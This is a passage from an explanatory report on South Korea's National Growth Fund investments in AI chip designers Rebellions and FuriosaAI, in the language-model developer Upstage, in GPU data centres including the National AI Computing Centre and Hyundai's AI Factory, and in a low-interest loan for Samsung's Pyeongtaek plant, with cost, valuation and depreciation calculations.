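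FuriosaAI has gained customers besides LG. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, rents out RNGD computing power through its cloud. Upstage, a developer of language models, uses the chip for live services. The fund has also invested in Upstage, so some of this demand depends on public money. FuriosaAI has also installed RNGD at a data centre in Lisbon and opened an office in Singapore. Its website shows the logos of more than 30 customers and partners, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, but does not give the size of their orders.

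The third-generation chip, code-named Stork, should address RNGD's main weakness, its slow memory, by using the much newer HBM4E. FuriosaAI is developing the chip with the American company Broadcom for AI agents, which call a model many times to finish one task. Financial News puts the planned work with Broadcom at more than 200 billion won, over half of what the fund invested. Unlike Rebellions, which has its chips made in South Korea, FuriosaAI will spend much of the money on suppliers in Taiwan and the United States.

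FuriosaAI is considering a stock market listing in 2027 or 2028, so it and Rebellions may soon compete for investors as well as customers.

### One national company or two?

The fund has put 620 billion won into the two rivals, about 6 percent of the 10 trillion won planned for AI and semiconductors in 2026. KDB has added 80 billion won.

The main argument for backing both Rebellions and FuriosaAI is that nobody yet knows which design is better. The companies use different architectures, foundries and partners, so a delay at Samsung's foundry would hurt Rebellions but not FuriosaAI. If each company had a 30 percent chance of becoming a serious competitor abroad, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 51 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Having two competing suppliers also gives Korean buyers an alternative if one raises its prices or falls behind.

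However, the companies share their largest risks. Nvidia could cut its prices, HBM could become scarcer, or customers could decide that leaving CUDA is too much trouble. Any of these would hurt both companies, so the benefit of a second investment is smaller than calculated.

The argument for concentrating the money is based on fixed costs. A chip costs about as much to design whether the company sells 10,000 or a million, and each firm has to pay for its own masks, compiler and engineers. Together they raised about $1 billion in 2026, a twentieth of what Nvidia agreed to pay in the Groq deal. A merged company could spend all of it on one product. In the example above, a merger would increase the odds of at least one success only if the merged company had a more than 51 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 30 percent for each firm alone.

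A merger would also destroy some of what the investors have paid for. The architectures are too different to combine easily, so the new company would probably have to abandon one chip and its software, along with the work customers such as LG or SK Telecom have done to use it. Rebellions has already absorbed one competitor, Sapeon, but it did so before either RNGD or the Rebel100 was in mass production.

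Kim Ki-tae of the FSC acknowledged in June that the fund's large investments cause intense competition among rivals. "This is not a domestic contest but a national competition," Kim told The Asia Business Daily, adding that companies should work together rather than waste energy fighting each other. This view fits the fund's position as a shareholder in both chip designers, since it gains little when one takes a Korean order from the other and much more when either takes one away from Nvidia.

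But Kim's answer does not address how the fund chooses companies, which is what a losing competitor would complain about. HyperAccel designs chips for the same market and attended the same meeting in March, yet by late June the fund had bought shares only in Rebellions, Upstage and FuriosaAI. An independent test of all the Korean chips on the same models would give the committee a better basis for choosing. It would be especially useful before the companies ask for money for another generation of chips, since each new manufacturing process makes it more expensive to keep developing two designs.

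## Upstage: state money for a Korean language model

Between its two chip investments, the fund decided to buy shares in Upstage, a start-up that develops language models called Solar and sells AI products to companies and government offices. On 30 April 2026 the fund's committee approved 560 billion won (about $381 million) in financing for Upstage, of which only 100 billion won (about $68 million) comes from the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund.

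### Who pays, and for what

Digital Today gives the planned sources of the money.

| Source | Billion won | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Strategic Industries Fund | 100 | 18 percent |
| KDB | 30 | 5 percent |
| Private investors, including SK Networks, Sage Partners, Woori Venture Partners and Mirae Asset | 430 | 77 percent |

The state therefore supplies less than a quarter of the round, compared with about half at Rebellions and FuriosaAI. The fund put two and a half times as much into Rebellions as into Upstage. Many reports attribute the whole Upstage round to the state, including the headline of The Korea Times' *Gov't to inject $380.6 mil. into Korean AI startup Upstage* (2026).

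The investors valued Upstage at about 1.3 trillion won before the deal, or 1.86 trillion with the new money.

fund's stake ≈ 100 ÷ 1,860 ≈ 5.4 percent

This is an estimate because the round's size of 560 billion won is tentative, according to Digital Today's *national ai computing centre to get public growth fund investment*. *업스테이지, 엔비디아 투자 유치···아마존·AMD 이어 빅테크 확보* (유, 2026) reports that Upstage had already raised 180 billion won in April in the first part of its Series C round, at a valuation above 1 trillion won, and was still raising the second part in November. The financing the committee approved appears to be this second part.

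For the fund to earn 10 percent a year for five years, Upstage would have to be worth about 3.7 trillion won, again assuming that new shares made up a fifth of the company after a listing. In the spring, the company hoped to list on the Kospi in the second half of 2026 at a valuation of up to 5 trillion won, which would more than double the fund's money. Mirae Asset's securities arm is one of the two lead underwriters for the listing, so the group is not a neutral judge of what the shares are worth.

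Upstage plans to spend the money on Solar and on its products for businesses. When the committee approved the deal, Upstage was examining the accounts of AXZ, which operates the web portal Daum, for a possible purchase. It has since taken control of AXZ. Daum has 30 years of Korean-language news, blogs and discussion groups, and Upstage wants to train its models on this text.

### Why the government wants a Korean model

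On 14 April 2026, sixteen days before the Upstage decision, the Financial Services Commission named sovereign AI as one of six new megaprojects. Sovereign AI means AI models and infrastructure that a country develops and controls itself. FnNews' *National Growth Fund’s Second Round* (2026) reports that officials chose the six mainly because they could produce tangible results soon after being funded. Upstage fit this criterion because it already had a model and customers. The committee had probably begun reviewing Upstage's proposal before the announcement.

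FnNews also reports that the six projects were to receive around 10 trillion won. This is a different 10 trillion won from the one in the March announcement, since it includes money for vaccines, display factories and wind farms.

Bae Kyung-hoon says that without a Korean model, South Korea could become subordinate to other nations as the United States and China compete, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, calls such a model a national security asset. Both are strong arguments against relying on foreign closed models, which run on the developer's own computers. The developer can raise prices or cut off a customer, either by choice or on its government's orders.

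They are weaker against open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A Korean ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, and nobody can take that copy away. The ministry would still depend on the Chinese developer for the next version, which might come late or not be open-weight. It also could not inspect the training data, which matters for military or intelligence work.

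A country could reduce these problems cheaply by training a foreign open-weight model further on Korean text. That would probably provide most of the benefit in language quality, but it would give Korean engineers less experience in training a large model from scratch, which they would need if good foreign models stopped being available. The case for paying for a model like Solar is therefore mostly as insurance against losing access to foreign models, and its value depends on how likely one thinks that is.

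The insurance is also incomplete. Upstage trains on Nvidia GPUs, and in November it announced that Nvidia would become a shareholder alongside Amazon and AMD, without disclosing how much Nvidia would invest. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, was still the largest shareholder in June, so the company was under Korean control.

### The Solar models

Upstage published Solar Open in January 2026 and a much larger successor in July. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

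| | Solar Open | Solar Open 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 102 billion | 250 billion, of which 15 billion per token |
| Training text | 20 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens, selected from 20 trillion |
| Score on Korean office work (Ko-GDPval) | 3.4 | 86.8 |

The main difficulty in training a Korean model is that there is far less text in Korean than in English. According to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the company used other models and programs to generate 4.5 trillion tokens of the first model's training text, more than a fifth of the total. For the second model, Upstage filtered its text for quality and rarity and trained on half as many tokens.

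After this stage, Upstage trained twelve models, each specializing in one field, and combined their skills in a single model by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of others. The single model generated its own answers and the specialists corrected them, so it learned from its own mistakes.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that in English the model matches the strongest open-weight models of similar size, and that it has the highest average score on a set of Korean tests, ahead of the faster, cheaper versions of closed foreign models. On Ko-GDPval, which tests models on writing the kind of documents Korean office workers produce, it roughly equals DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with more than six times as many parameters. The report also says that Upstage's training for agents needs to make the model better at checking its own work.

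Solar Open 2 does less well on general ability. It scored 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests, while Motif 3, from the Korean start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47 and ranked tenth in the world. A company that wants Korean reports written cheaply might still reasonably choose Solar if it doesn't need the most capable model.

The model's size also suits Korean chips fairly well. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on six of FuriosaAI's RNGD cards, and the chips would read only about 15 gigabytes of them per token for a single user.

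### Did Upstage train Solar Open from scratch?

In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, alleged that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model. If true, this would have undermined the claim that Solar Open was a sovereign model. The evidence was that the two models had very similar normalisation weights, which rescale numbers as they pass through the network and make up a tiny fraction of its parameters.

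Upstage denied the allegation and presented its training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a public session. The head of Sionic AI then apologised.

The original evidence was weak because it compared normalisation weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. These weights are usually all positive and of similar size, so even unrelated lists score highly. For example, (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.8, 1.3) have a cosine similarity of 0.93, although the second is low where the first is high. Training logs are much better evidence, because they show the model's errors falling gradually from the high level of an untrained network.

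The only weights Solar Open 2 reuses come from Solar Open, and they make up about 2.3 percent of the new model's parameters. Upstage had changed the design too much to reuse the rest.

### The competition for a national model

The science ministry supports Upstage separately, through a competition to develop a national foundation model, a large general model that companies can adapt to many uses. The ministry lends the teams GPUs, provides data, and eliminates the weakest team or teams after each stage. The goal is a model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the best foreign models from the previous six months.

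In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Upstage, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, then changed its rules to let in another team, led by Motif. On 18 August it eliminated Motif and kept Upstage, LG and SK Telecom, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

Motif objected, because its model had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis index.

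| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

This could happen because the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, including the index, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user ratings. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four points, which is consistent with multiplying the index by 25/100. By the same formula, its lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 points. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user ratings, enough to cancel such a lead.

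Ryu said Motif had done worse on usability and practical application. The ministry praised Upstage for its work with Daum and FuriosaAI, so two companies in which the fund has an interest helped Upstage advance. The ministry did not publish the teams' individual scores, and Upstage's rank among the three is unknown. Motif asked for those scores and asked whether users could see which company's model they were rating. The ministry replied that it had agreed on the criteria with the teams beforehand (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Bae conceded that a competition designed a year and a half earlier might no longer suit a field that changes every few months.

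Some developers were also suspected of tuning their models to the benchmark. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

The ministry is giving each remaining team, including Upstage, the use of about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the second half of 2026. Renting them would cost about 40 billion won (just under $30 million), two fifths of what the fund is investing in Upstage. The third stage runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to choose two winners in mid-February.

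### A presidential adviser with Upstage shares

The fund's investment complicated Upstage's place in the competition. An investment banker quoted in *Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory* (Jun, 2026) said that taking part was one of the main supports for the company's valuation. The science ministry therefore runs a competition that affects the price of shares the fund is buying. A ministry official told Digital Today that the investment would earn Upstage no extra points. An employee of another AI developer accepted this but argued that the money would still help Upstage by letting it spend more on its model.

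Ha Jung-woo, the president's senior secretary for AI from June 2025 to April 2026, owned shares in Upstage. The company entered the competition and received money from the fund while he was in office, which Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister who defeated Ha in a parliamentary by-election in June, called a serious conflict of interest.

Upstage answered that Ha had become a non-executive adviser on AI education in 2021 and had received the shares as payment, to vest over six years. When Ha entered government, the 4,444 unvested shares went back to Kim Sung-hoon at their face value of 100 won each, and the other 5,556 went into a blind trust, which Ha has no say in managing. A lawyer close to Han suspected that Kim was only holding the returned shares for Ha, since they were reportedly worth tens of thousands of won each.

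Selling unvested shares back at face value is normal in start-ups, and nobody has published evidence that Ha influenced the fund's committee. But an official still knows which shares went into a blind trust. Upstage's answer covers how Ha got and gave up the shares, but not whether Ha took part in decisions about the company. A record showing that Ha was absent from those decisions would be a better answer.

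### The separate plan for 4.7 trillion won

In September 2026 the science ministry proposed spending 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) on a more ambitious model, 47 times what the National Growth Fund is investing in Upstage. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the money will come from a new Future Response Fund, intended to smooth out swings in tax revenue and make long-term investments. The two investments are easy to confuse because the new project also involves buying shares, and KDB will review its finances.

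Most of the money is for hardware. The proposed budget included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). The data would cost about 0.8 won per token, or $590 per million, far too much for ordinary web pages, so the ministry presumably wants material that experts write or check. On 2 December the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget, with 4.6 trillion won for the model, including GPUs, data and support for researchers (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*).

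According to Ryu, companies and experts told the ministry that lending 1,000 GPUs to each of several teams would not close the gap with the best models. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the preview of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, convinced officials and companies in April that the race had entered a new phase. Private investors are to match the state's money. Even so, Ryu thinks competing with the richest American companies is unrealistic and hopes to come close to the best Chinese open models.

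That goal makes the insurance argument especially important, because if the project succeeds, South Korea will have paid trillions of won for a model about as capable as ones it can download for free. The spending would be hard to justify by performance alone, but it makes sense if officials expect the free models to become unavailable or cannot trust them with sensitive work.

The ministry first considered giving the project to the two winners of the existing competition. Bae told parliament in October that it switched to an open call, and from giving grants to buying shares, because giving 10,000 GPUs to chosen companies would have looked like favouritism. According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha still feared that the project would give one group exclusive privileges. Park's complaint was about the new project, not the investment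 in Upstage.

Upstage can apply, but winning the competition will not guarantee it a place. The ministry planned to open the call in December and choose the recipients as early as February, around the time it picks the competition's two winners. If Upstage is chosen in neither, the fund will own part of a company competing with a far better-financed Korean model as well as foreign ones. Upstage would then depend more on winning customers through Daum and its business products, and on its plan to add other Asian languages to Solar, which 안 and 서 (2026) describe in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*.

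## GPU data centres: the National AI Computing Centre and Hyundai's AI Factory

On 30 April 2026, at the meeting where it backed Upstage, the fund's committee also approved an investment in the National AI Computing Centre, a data centre in the far south-west that will rent computing power to Korean companies and researchers. On 26 November it approved financing for HMG AI Factory, a company that will buy about 20,000 GPUs for Hyundai Motor Group. The Advanced Strategic Industries Fund's contributions so far are 18 billion won (about $12 million) for the national centre and 1.216 trillion won (about $908 million) for Hyundai's project.

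### Who owns the national centre

A special purpose company, Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), will build and run the national centre. The company began operating in June 2026, with its head office in Haenam county, South Jeolla province, where the centre will be built. Its first chief executive, Ahn Jeong-tae, was formerly finance chief of Samsung SDS. The stakes in the table come from 장 (2026), in *[단독] 국가AI컴퓨팅센터, 닻 올렸다…초대 대표에 삼성SDS 재무통 안정태 선임*, and the amounts are calculated from KOACC's capital of 400 billion won (about $272 million).

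| Shareholder | Stake (percent) | Billion won |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDS | 30 | 120 |
| The state | 29 | 116 |
| Naver Cloud | 26.1 | 104 |
| Other members of Samsung SDS's group | 14.9 | 60 |

According to Digital Today, the state's 116 billion won consists of 80 billion from the government budget, which KDB invests on the state's behalf; 18 billion from the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund; and 18 billion from an infrastructure fund of the state-owned Industrial Bank of Korea. The budget money is ordinary public spending and is more than four times the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund's contribution.

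The other members include Samsung Electronics, Samsung C&T, Kakao, KT and the regional government, so part of what official figures call private capital is public money, but the companies can still outvote the state. They may also earn money from KOACC as suppliers. Samsung SDS will oversee construction and operations, and Samsung C&T is a builder, although KOACC had not chosen a construction company as of June. A shareholder that also sells to KOACC can profit by charging it high prices at the other shareholders' expense, so the state has good reason to check these contracts closely.

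The project will cost about 2.5 trillion won (about $1.7 billion), and KOACC plans to borrow most of it. If it borrows the full 2.1 trillion won that its capital does not cover, its debt will be more than five times its equity. The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage* reports that the fund will support the project with loans as well as shares, so the fund's contribution could become much larger than 18 billion won.

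### Why nobody bid at first

The science ministry invited bids for the centre twice in the first half of 2025 and received none. Under the original terms, the state would have owned 51 percent of the special purpose company, so the private partners would have supplied nearly half the capital without gaining control. The state could also have required them to buy back its shares even if the centre did badly, which would have made the public money more like a loan. The ministry also wanted half of the centre's chips to be Korean by 2030, although few customers had used Korean chips.

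In September 2025 the ministry tried again with a public stake below 30 percent, no obligation to buy back shares and no quota for Korean chips. These terms were considerably better for companies. Even so, Samsung SDS's group was the only bidder when the tender closed on 21 October, as 안 (2026) reports in *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화*. The ministry therefore had no rival offer to compare with Samsung's on price or on plans for Korean chips.

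Bae Kyung-hoon gave a different reason at the ground-breaking ceremony on 3 August 2026. He said that people worried AI data centres made little profit when the ministry first advertised the project, but that the mood had since completely reversed. Both explanations are plausible and compatible, since companies that expect a thin profit will be less willing to accept a state majority or untested chips. If the market has turned as much as Bae says, the ministry could probably ask more of bidders in its next tender.

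### Site, schedule and power

KOACC is building the centre on a plot of about 49,000 square metres in Solaseado, a planned town in Haenam with plenty of land and renewable energy. The centre should open in 2028 with 15,000 AI chips. To serve some customers sooner, KOACC will install part of the equipment in an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027.

The power supply will be 40 megawatts at first, or about 2.7 kilowatts per chip, including power for the servers and cooling. This looks sufficient, because Nvidia announced in July 2026 that Naver would expand another data centre to 200 megawatts for roughly 100,000 GPUs of the newer Vera Rubin generation, or about 2 kilowatts each.

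The plan for 2030 is harder to reconcile with these figures. 한 (2026), in *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*, reports that the centre will grow to 80 megawatts and 50,000 GPUs, or 1.6 kilowatts per GPU. At Naver's 2 kilowatts per GPU, it would need 100 megawatts. Korean NPUs could bring that down to 80 megawatts, since a FuriosaAI card draws at most 180 watts, but they would have to replace many of the planned GPUs.

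The expansion also needs more money. Another 35,000 GPUs at 110 million won each, roughly what Hyundai expects to pay, would cost 3.9 trillion won, more than the whole first stage. At the same price, the 15,000 chips for 2028 would cost 1.65 trillion won, leaving about 850 billion won for the building, cooling and power equipment.

KOACC has applied to the state-controlled utility Korea Electric Power for electricity and is laying a water pipe. The floating solar plant that developers proposed to the fund in 2025 could supply part of the power, but the data centre will also run at night, so it will still need the grid or a very large amount of storage.

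Local expectations are high. 한 also gives an estimate that construction will create about 20,000 jobs and 6 trillion won in wider economic benefits. That is more than one job for each of the building's 16,978 square metres of floor area, so the estimate presumably includes work at suppliers across the country. Few of those jobs will remain in Haenam once the servers are running.

### Who can use it, and at what price

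KOACC will offer its computing power to start-ups, smaller companies, universities and research institutes, and will meet some of the government's own needs. The ministry has promised "reasonable" prices but has not announced any. It is considering vouchers and discounts for users with little access to such equipment, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*.

A rough calculation shows what KOACC would have to charge. The project costs 167 million won per chip. If KOACC recovers this over five years and customers use the chips 80 percent of the time, each hour of use has to bring in:

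167 million ÷ (5 × 8,760 × 0.8) ≈ 4,800 won

Electricity and interest might add another 1,000 won, and staff would cost extra. Renting one of the B200 GPUs that the ministry lends to teams in the national model competition would cost roughly 9,000 won an hour. KOACC could therefore charge much less and still cover its costs, as long as its chips are busy. If customers used them only 40 percent of the time, the 4,800 won would double to about 9,500.

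The main commercial risk is therefore unused capacity, since start-ups and universities are not the steadiest customers. The ministry seems aware of this risk. *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry will work with the FSC to help KOACC find users and funding for its first years. If that help takes the form of vouchers, the government budget will pay part of the user fees that repay the loans, and the centre will cost the public more than its 29 percent stake suggests.

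### What the ministry gets when it buys GPUs itself

The ministry has also bought GPUs outright. It spent 1.46 trillion won on them in 2025, and three cloud companies install and run the GPUs from that purchase. The OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) gives the numbers for each company.

| Company | GPUs | Of which for the government |
|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200 | 6,120 |
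| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200 | 2,296 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200 | 2,040 |
| *Total* | *13,136* | *10,456* |

Some reports of the purchase mention 10,000 GPUs and others 13,000 because the companies keep about a fifth of the GPUs for their own business. This share is in effect part of their payment for running the rest. The government pays 111 million won for each GPU in the batch, or 140 million for each one it can use.

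Universities, research institutes and companies can apply for time on the government's share. The ministry and the cloud companies choose among the proposals and can reassign idle GPUs to other projects. Buying the chips gives the state full control over who uses them, but the state does not get its money back. If KOACC does well, the state will still own 29 percent of a profitable company, and private shareholders and lenders will have paid for most of the equipment.

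### Hyundai's 2.2 trillion won

HMG AI Factory is a special purpose company that Hyundai set up to buy and run GPUs at Saemangeum, an industrial zone on reclaimed land in North Jeolla province. The FSC named the development of Saemangeum as a megaproject in April 2026. The GPU purchase is the first part of a 9 trillion won plan there that also includes robotics, energy and solar power, as Choi (2026) reports in *Korea backs Hyundai AI project in W4.3tr growth fund approvals*. The financing totals 2.2041 trillion won (about $1.65 billion). 도 gives the full breakdown.

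| Billion won | Equity | Loans | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Strategic Industries Fund | 216.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,216.0 | 55 percent |
| Private lenders | – | 763.3 | 763.3 | 35 percent |
| Hyundai companies | 224.8 | – | 224.8 | 10 percent |
| *Total* | *440.8* | *1,763.3* | *2,204.1* | *100 percent* |

debt ÷ equity = 1,763.3 ÷ 440.8 ≈ 4.0

The Hyundai companies hold 51 percent of the shares and the fund 49 percent. Hyundai therefore controls the company and can use about 20,000 GPUs while putting up a tenth of the money. Its companies will pay the rest over time through their leases.

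The cost per GPU is about 110 million won, or $82,000, almost the same as in the ministry's purchase. Hyundai has not named a model, but at this price it is more likely to buy Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, than Vera Rubin GPUs. The science ministry budgeted 385 million won for each Vera Rubin GPU, and at that price HMG AI Factory could afford only about 5,700. NVIDIA announced in July that Hyundai's plans involve 50,000 Blackwell GPUs.

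HMG AI Factory will lease the GPUs to Hyundai Motor, Kia and other group companies, which will use them to train and run AI models for self-driving cars and robots. The arrangement lets these companies share one large cluster and spread its cost over years. It also limits their losses if HMG AI Factory cannot repay its loans, because the lenders would normally have no claim on Hyundai Motor unless it had guaranteed the debt.

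Hyundai could certainly have borrowed from commercial banks. The fund's cheap loan saves it some interest, but probably less than the size of the loan suggests. In April, the fund lent Naver 400 billion won for a data centre and GPUs at a rate in the 3 percent range, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Provides 400 Billion Won Low-Interest Loan for Naver*. If Hyundai repays the fund's 1 trillion won in equal parts over seven years, each percentage point below the market rate will save it about 40 billion won in total, less than 2 percent of the project's cost. The fund's share purchase may matter more to Hyundai, because it nearly halves the cash the group must put in at the start.

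### GPUs that age faster than the loan

A lender to an ordinary factory can expect the building and much of the machinery to be worth something after ten years. GPUs lose value much faster because Nvidia releases a better generation roughly every year. Faisal (2026) notes in *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs* that this pace will test whether buying chips with borrowed money makes financial sense.

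Reports of the approval do not give the length of the loans. The fund's loans to LG Energy Solution and Doosan Tesna were for seven and ten years, so the table includes both lengths and a shorter one of five years. Its figures are based on the assumptions that HMG AI Factory spends all the money on GPUs, that the GPUs lose 30 percent of their remaining value each year, and that the company repays an equal part of its debt each year.

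| Years after purchase | Value of the GPUs (billion won) | Debt, 5-year loan | Debt, 7-year loan | Debt, 10-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,204 | 1,763 | 1,763 | 1,763 |
| 1 | 1,543 | 1,411 | 1,511 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 1,080 | 1,058 | 1,260 | 1,411 |
| 3 | 756 | 705 | 1,008 | 1,234 |
| 4 | 529 | 353 | 756 | 1,058 |
| 5 | 370 | 0 | 504 | 882 |

With a five-year loan, the GPUs are always worth more than the debt. With a seven-year loan they are worth less than the debt from the second year, and with a ten-year loan from the first. These results depend heavily on how fast the GPUs are assumed to lose value. If they lost 20 percent a year, they would always be worth more than the debt on a seven-year loan. Used GPUs could hold their value fairly well if new ones remain scarce and expensive, as the rising price of HBM suggests they might.

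As long as Hyundai Motor and Kia, both large, established companies, keep making their lease payments, the lenders get their money back whatever a used GPU is worth. The length of the leases is therefore more important than the resale price. If Hyundai companies have to keep paying until HMG AI Factory has repaid its debt, the fund is in effect lending to Hyundai, which is fairly safe. If they can leave early, they are most likely to do so when better chips have made the old ones unattractive to anyone else.

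If they left after three years of a seven-year loan, the sale of the GPUs would leave the lenders 252 billion won short. If all the lenders ranked equally, the fund would lose 143 billion won of its loan and all 216 billion won of its shares, a total of 359 billion won. Hyundai would lose less, its 225 billion won, despite having caused the loss. The fund should have insisted on a minimum lease term or a guarantee from Hyundai Motor, either of which would remove most of this risk.

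The construction schedule adds to the problem because the chips would be an old design when the centre opens. Nvidia announced the Blackwell generation in 2024, and according to Faisal, Hyundai aims to start building at Saemangeum in March 2027 and begin regular service in early 2030. If Hyundai bought the chips in 2028 and stored them for two years, they would lose about half their value before being used, based on the example above. Hyundai can avoid this by ordering later or by running the GPUs in another data centre first, as KOACC plans to do in 2027. It could also switch to a newer generation, but would then get fewer GPUs for its money or need a larger loan.

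The national centre's chips will age too, and the centre is less protected because it will have more debt for each won of equity and no parent companies that need its chips every day. But more of its money goes into a building, a power connection and cooling equipment, which the next generation of chips can also use.

### Paying Nvidia while trying to rival it

The Hyundai deal alone commits almost twice as much of the fund's money to GPUs as the 620 billion won the fund has put into Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Besides the loan to Naver, the fund also approved 500 billion won in shares and subordinated loans in May for two data centres of the Smilegate group, The Asia Business Daily reported. The two tracks of the government's strategy are therefore very unequal in size. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the chip designers received risk capital, whereas most of the money for data centres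 consists of loans that the fund expects back.

The government argues that South Korea needs computing power now and cannot wait for its own chips. At the ground-breaking in Haenam, Bae recalled that only two years earlier officials had been worrying about how many GPUs the country had.

This answer is convincing for training, because the Korean data-centre chips are built for inference and neither Upstage nor Hyundai could use them to train a large model. GPU clusters can even create demand for Korean chips. For example, Hyundai will train robot models at Saemangeum, and its partner DeepX makes chips that can run such models inside the robot.

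Refusing to finance GPUs would also do little to reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia. The two projects involve about 35,000 chips, while Naver alone plans a site with roughly 100,000 GPUs. In June 2026 the government announced plans with companies such as SK, GS and Naver for 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres outside the Seoul region by 2029, according to 박 (2026), in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트] 정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차*. The first stage of the national centre amounts to about 0.5 percent of that capacity.

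Urgency is a weaker reason to buy GPUs for inference, and weaker still for data centres that open in 2028 and 2030. Korean chips should be available in quantity by then if FuriosaAI and Rebellions keep to their production plans. Each GPU that a centre then installs for inference is a sale that a Korean designer could have competed for, and the centre's users will meanwhile have written more software for Nvidia's tools.

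The state has most influence over the choice of chips at the national centre, but it gave up its quota for Korean chips to attract a bidder. The 15,000 chips are to include some Korean NPUs, but the ministry has not said how many. People in the industry told 장 that they expected 15,000 GPUs. KOACC will also set up a zone where designers can test new chips, and its commercial services will use the ones that perform well. The FSC expects the centre to reduce dependence on foreign GPUs in the medium to long term, according to Digital Today. At first the centre will increase that dependence, since almost all of its chips will probably come from Nvidia.

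Dropping the quota was still a reasonable decision. A centre that had to fill half its racks with chips its customers did not want would have struggled to repay its loans, and foreign buyers would have learned very little about the chips from a forced sale. Some of KOACC's shareholders also have their own reasons to try Korean chips, since Samsung and KT own shares in Rebellions and Samsung SDS is a FuriosaAI customer.

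How KOACC sells its services may affect its use of Korean chips more than a quota would. Customers who rent GPUs by the hour will usually want Nvidia's, because existing software runs on them, but customers who pay for the tokens a model produces do not need to know which chip produced them. Bae described the centre in August as a "token factory". If KOACC sells a large part of its capacity by the token, its engineers can move work to Korean chips wherever they are cheaper, and customers will not have to rewrite anything. Hyundai's project cannot switch to Korean chips in this way, because the fund approved the money specifically for GPUs.

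## The low-interest loan for Samsung's Pyeongtaek plant

On 26 February 2026, a month before the fund bought shares in Rebellions, its committee approved 2.5 trillion won (roughly $1.7 billion) in loans for Samsung Electronics, one of the most profitable companies in the world. Samsung is building a fifth production line at its Pyeongtaek complex. The loans equal a quarter of the 10 trillion won that the government promised for AI and semiconductors three weeks later.

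### Lenders and terms

The whole line will cost 60 trillion won, but the loans are for a first phase costing 8.8 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Pyeongtaek Plant 5 Selected*. Samsung pays for most of that phase itself.

| Source | Trillion won | Share of the first phase | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | 6.3 | 71.6 percent | – |
| Advanced Strategic Industries Fund | 2.0 | 22.7 percent | About the government bond rate |
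| Five commercial banks | 0.5 | 5.7 percent | In the 3 percent range |
| *Total* | *8.8* | *100 percent* | |

The split between the fund and the banks comes from The Korea Times' *5 major banks plan $350 million low-interest loan for Samsung chip plant* (2026), published four weeks before the approval. At that time, KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana, Woori and NH NongHyup were each considering lending 100 billion won, on top of a separate loan of 2 trillion won. Together, these loans would total 2.5 trillion won, the amount the committee later approved.

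The lenders will provide the money "over five years", which could mean that they will pay it out in stages over that period or that Samsung must repay it within five years. The loan's value depends on which reading is correct.

The five banks' parent groups have each pledged 10 trillion won to the National Growth Fund. A loan to Samsung is an easy way to start fulfilling that pledge, because Samsung is very unlikely to default. The private half of the programme can therefore grow without banks taking the risks the government wants them to take.

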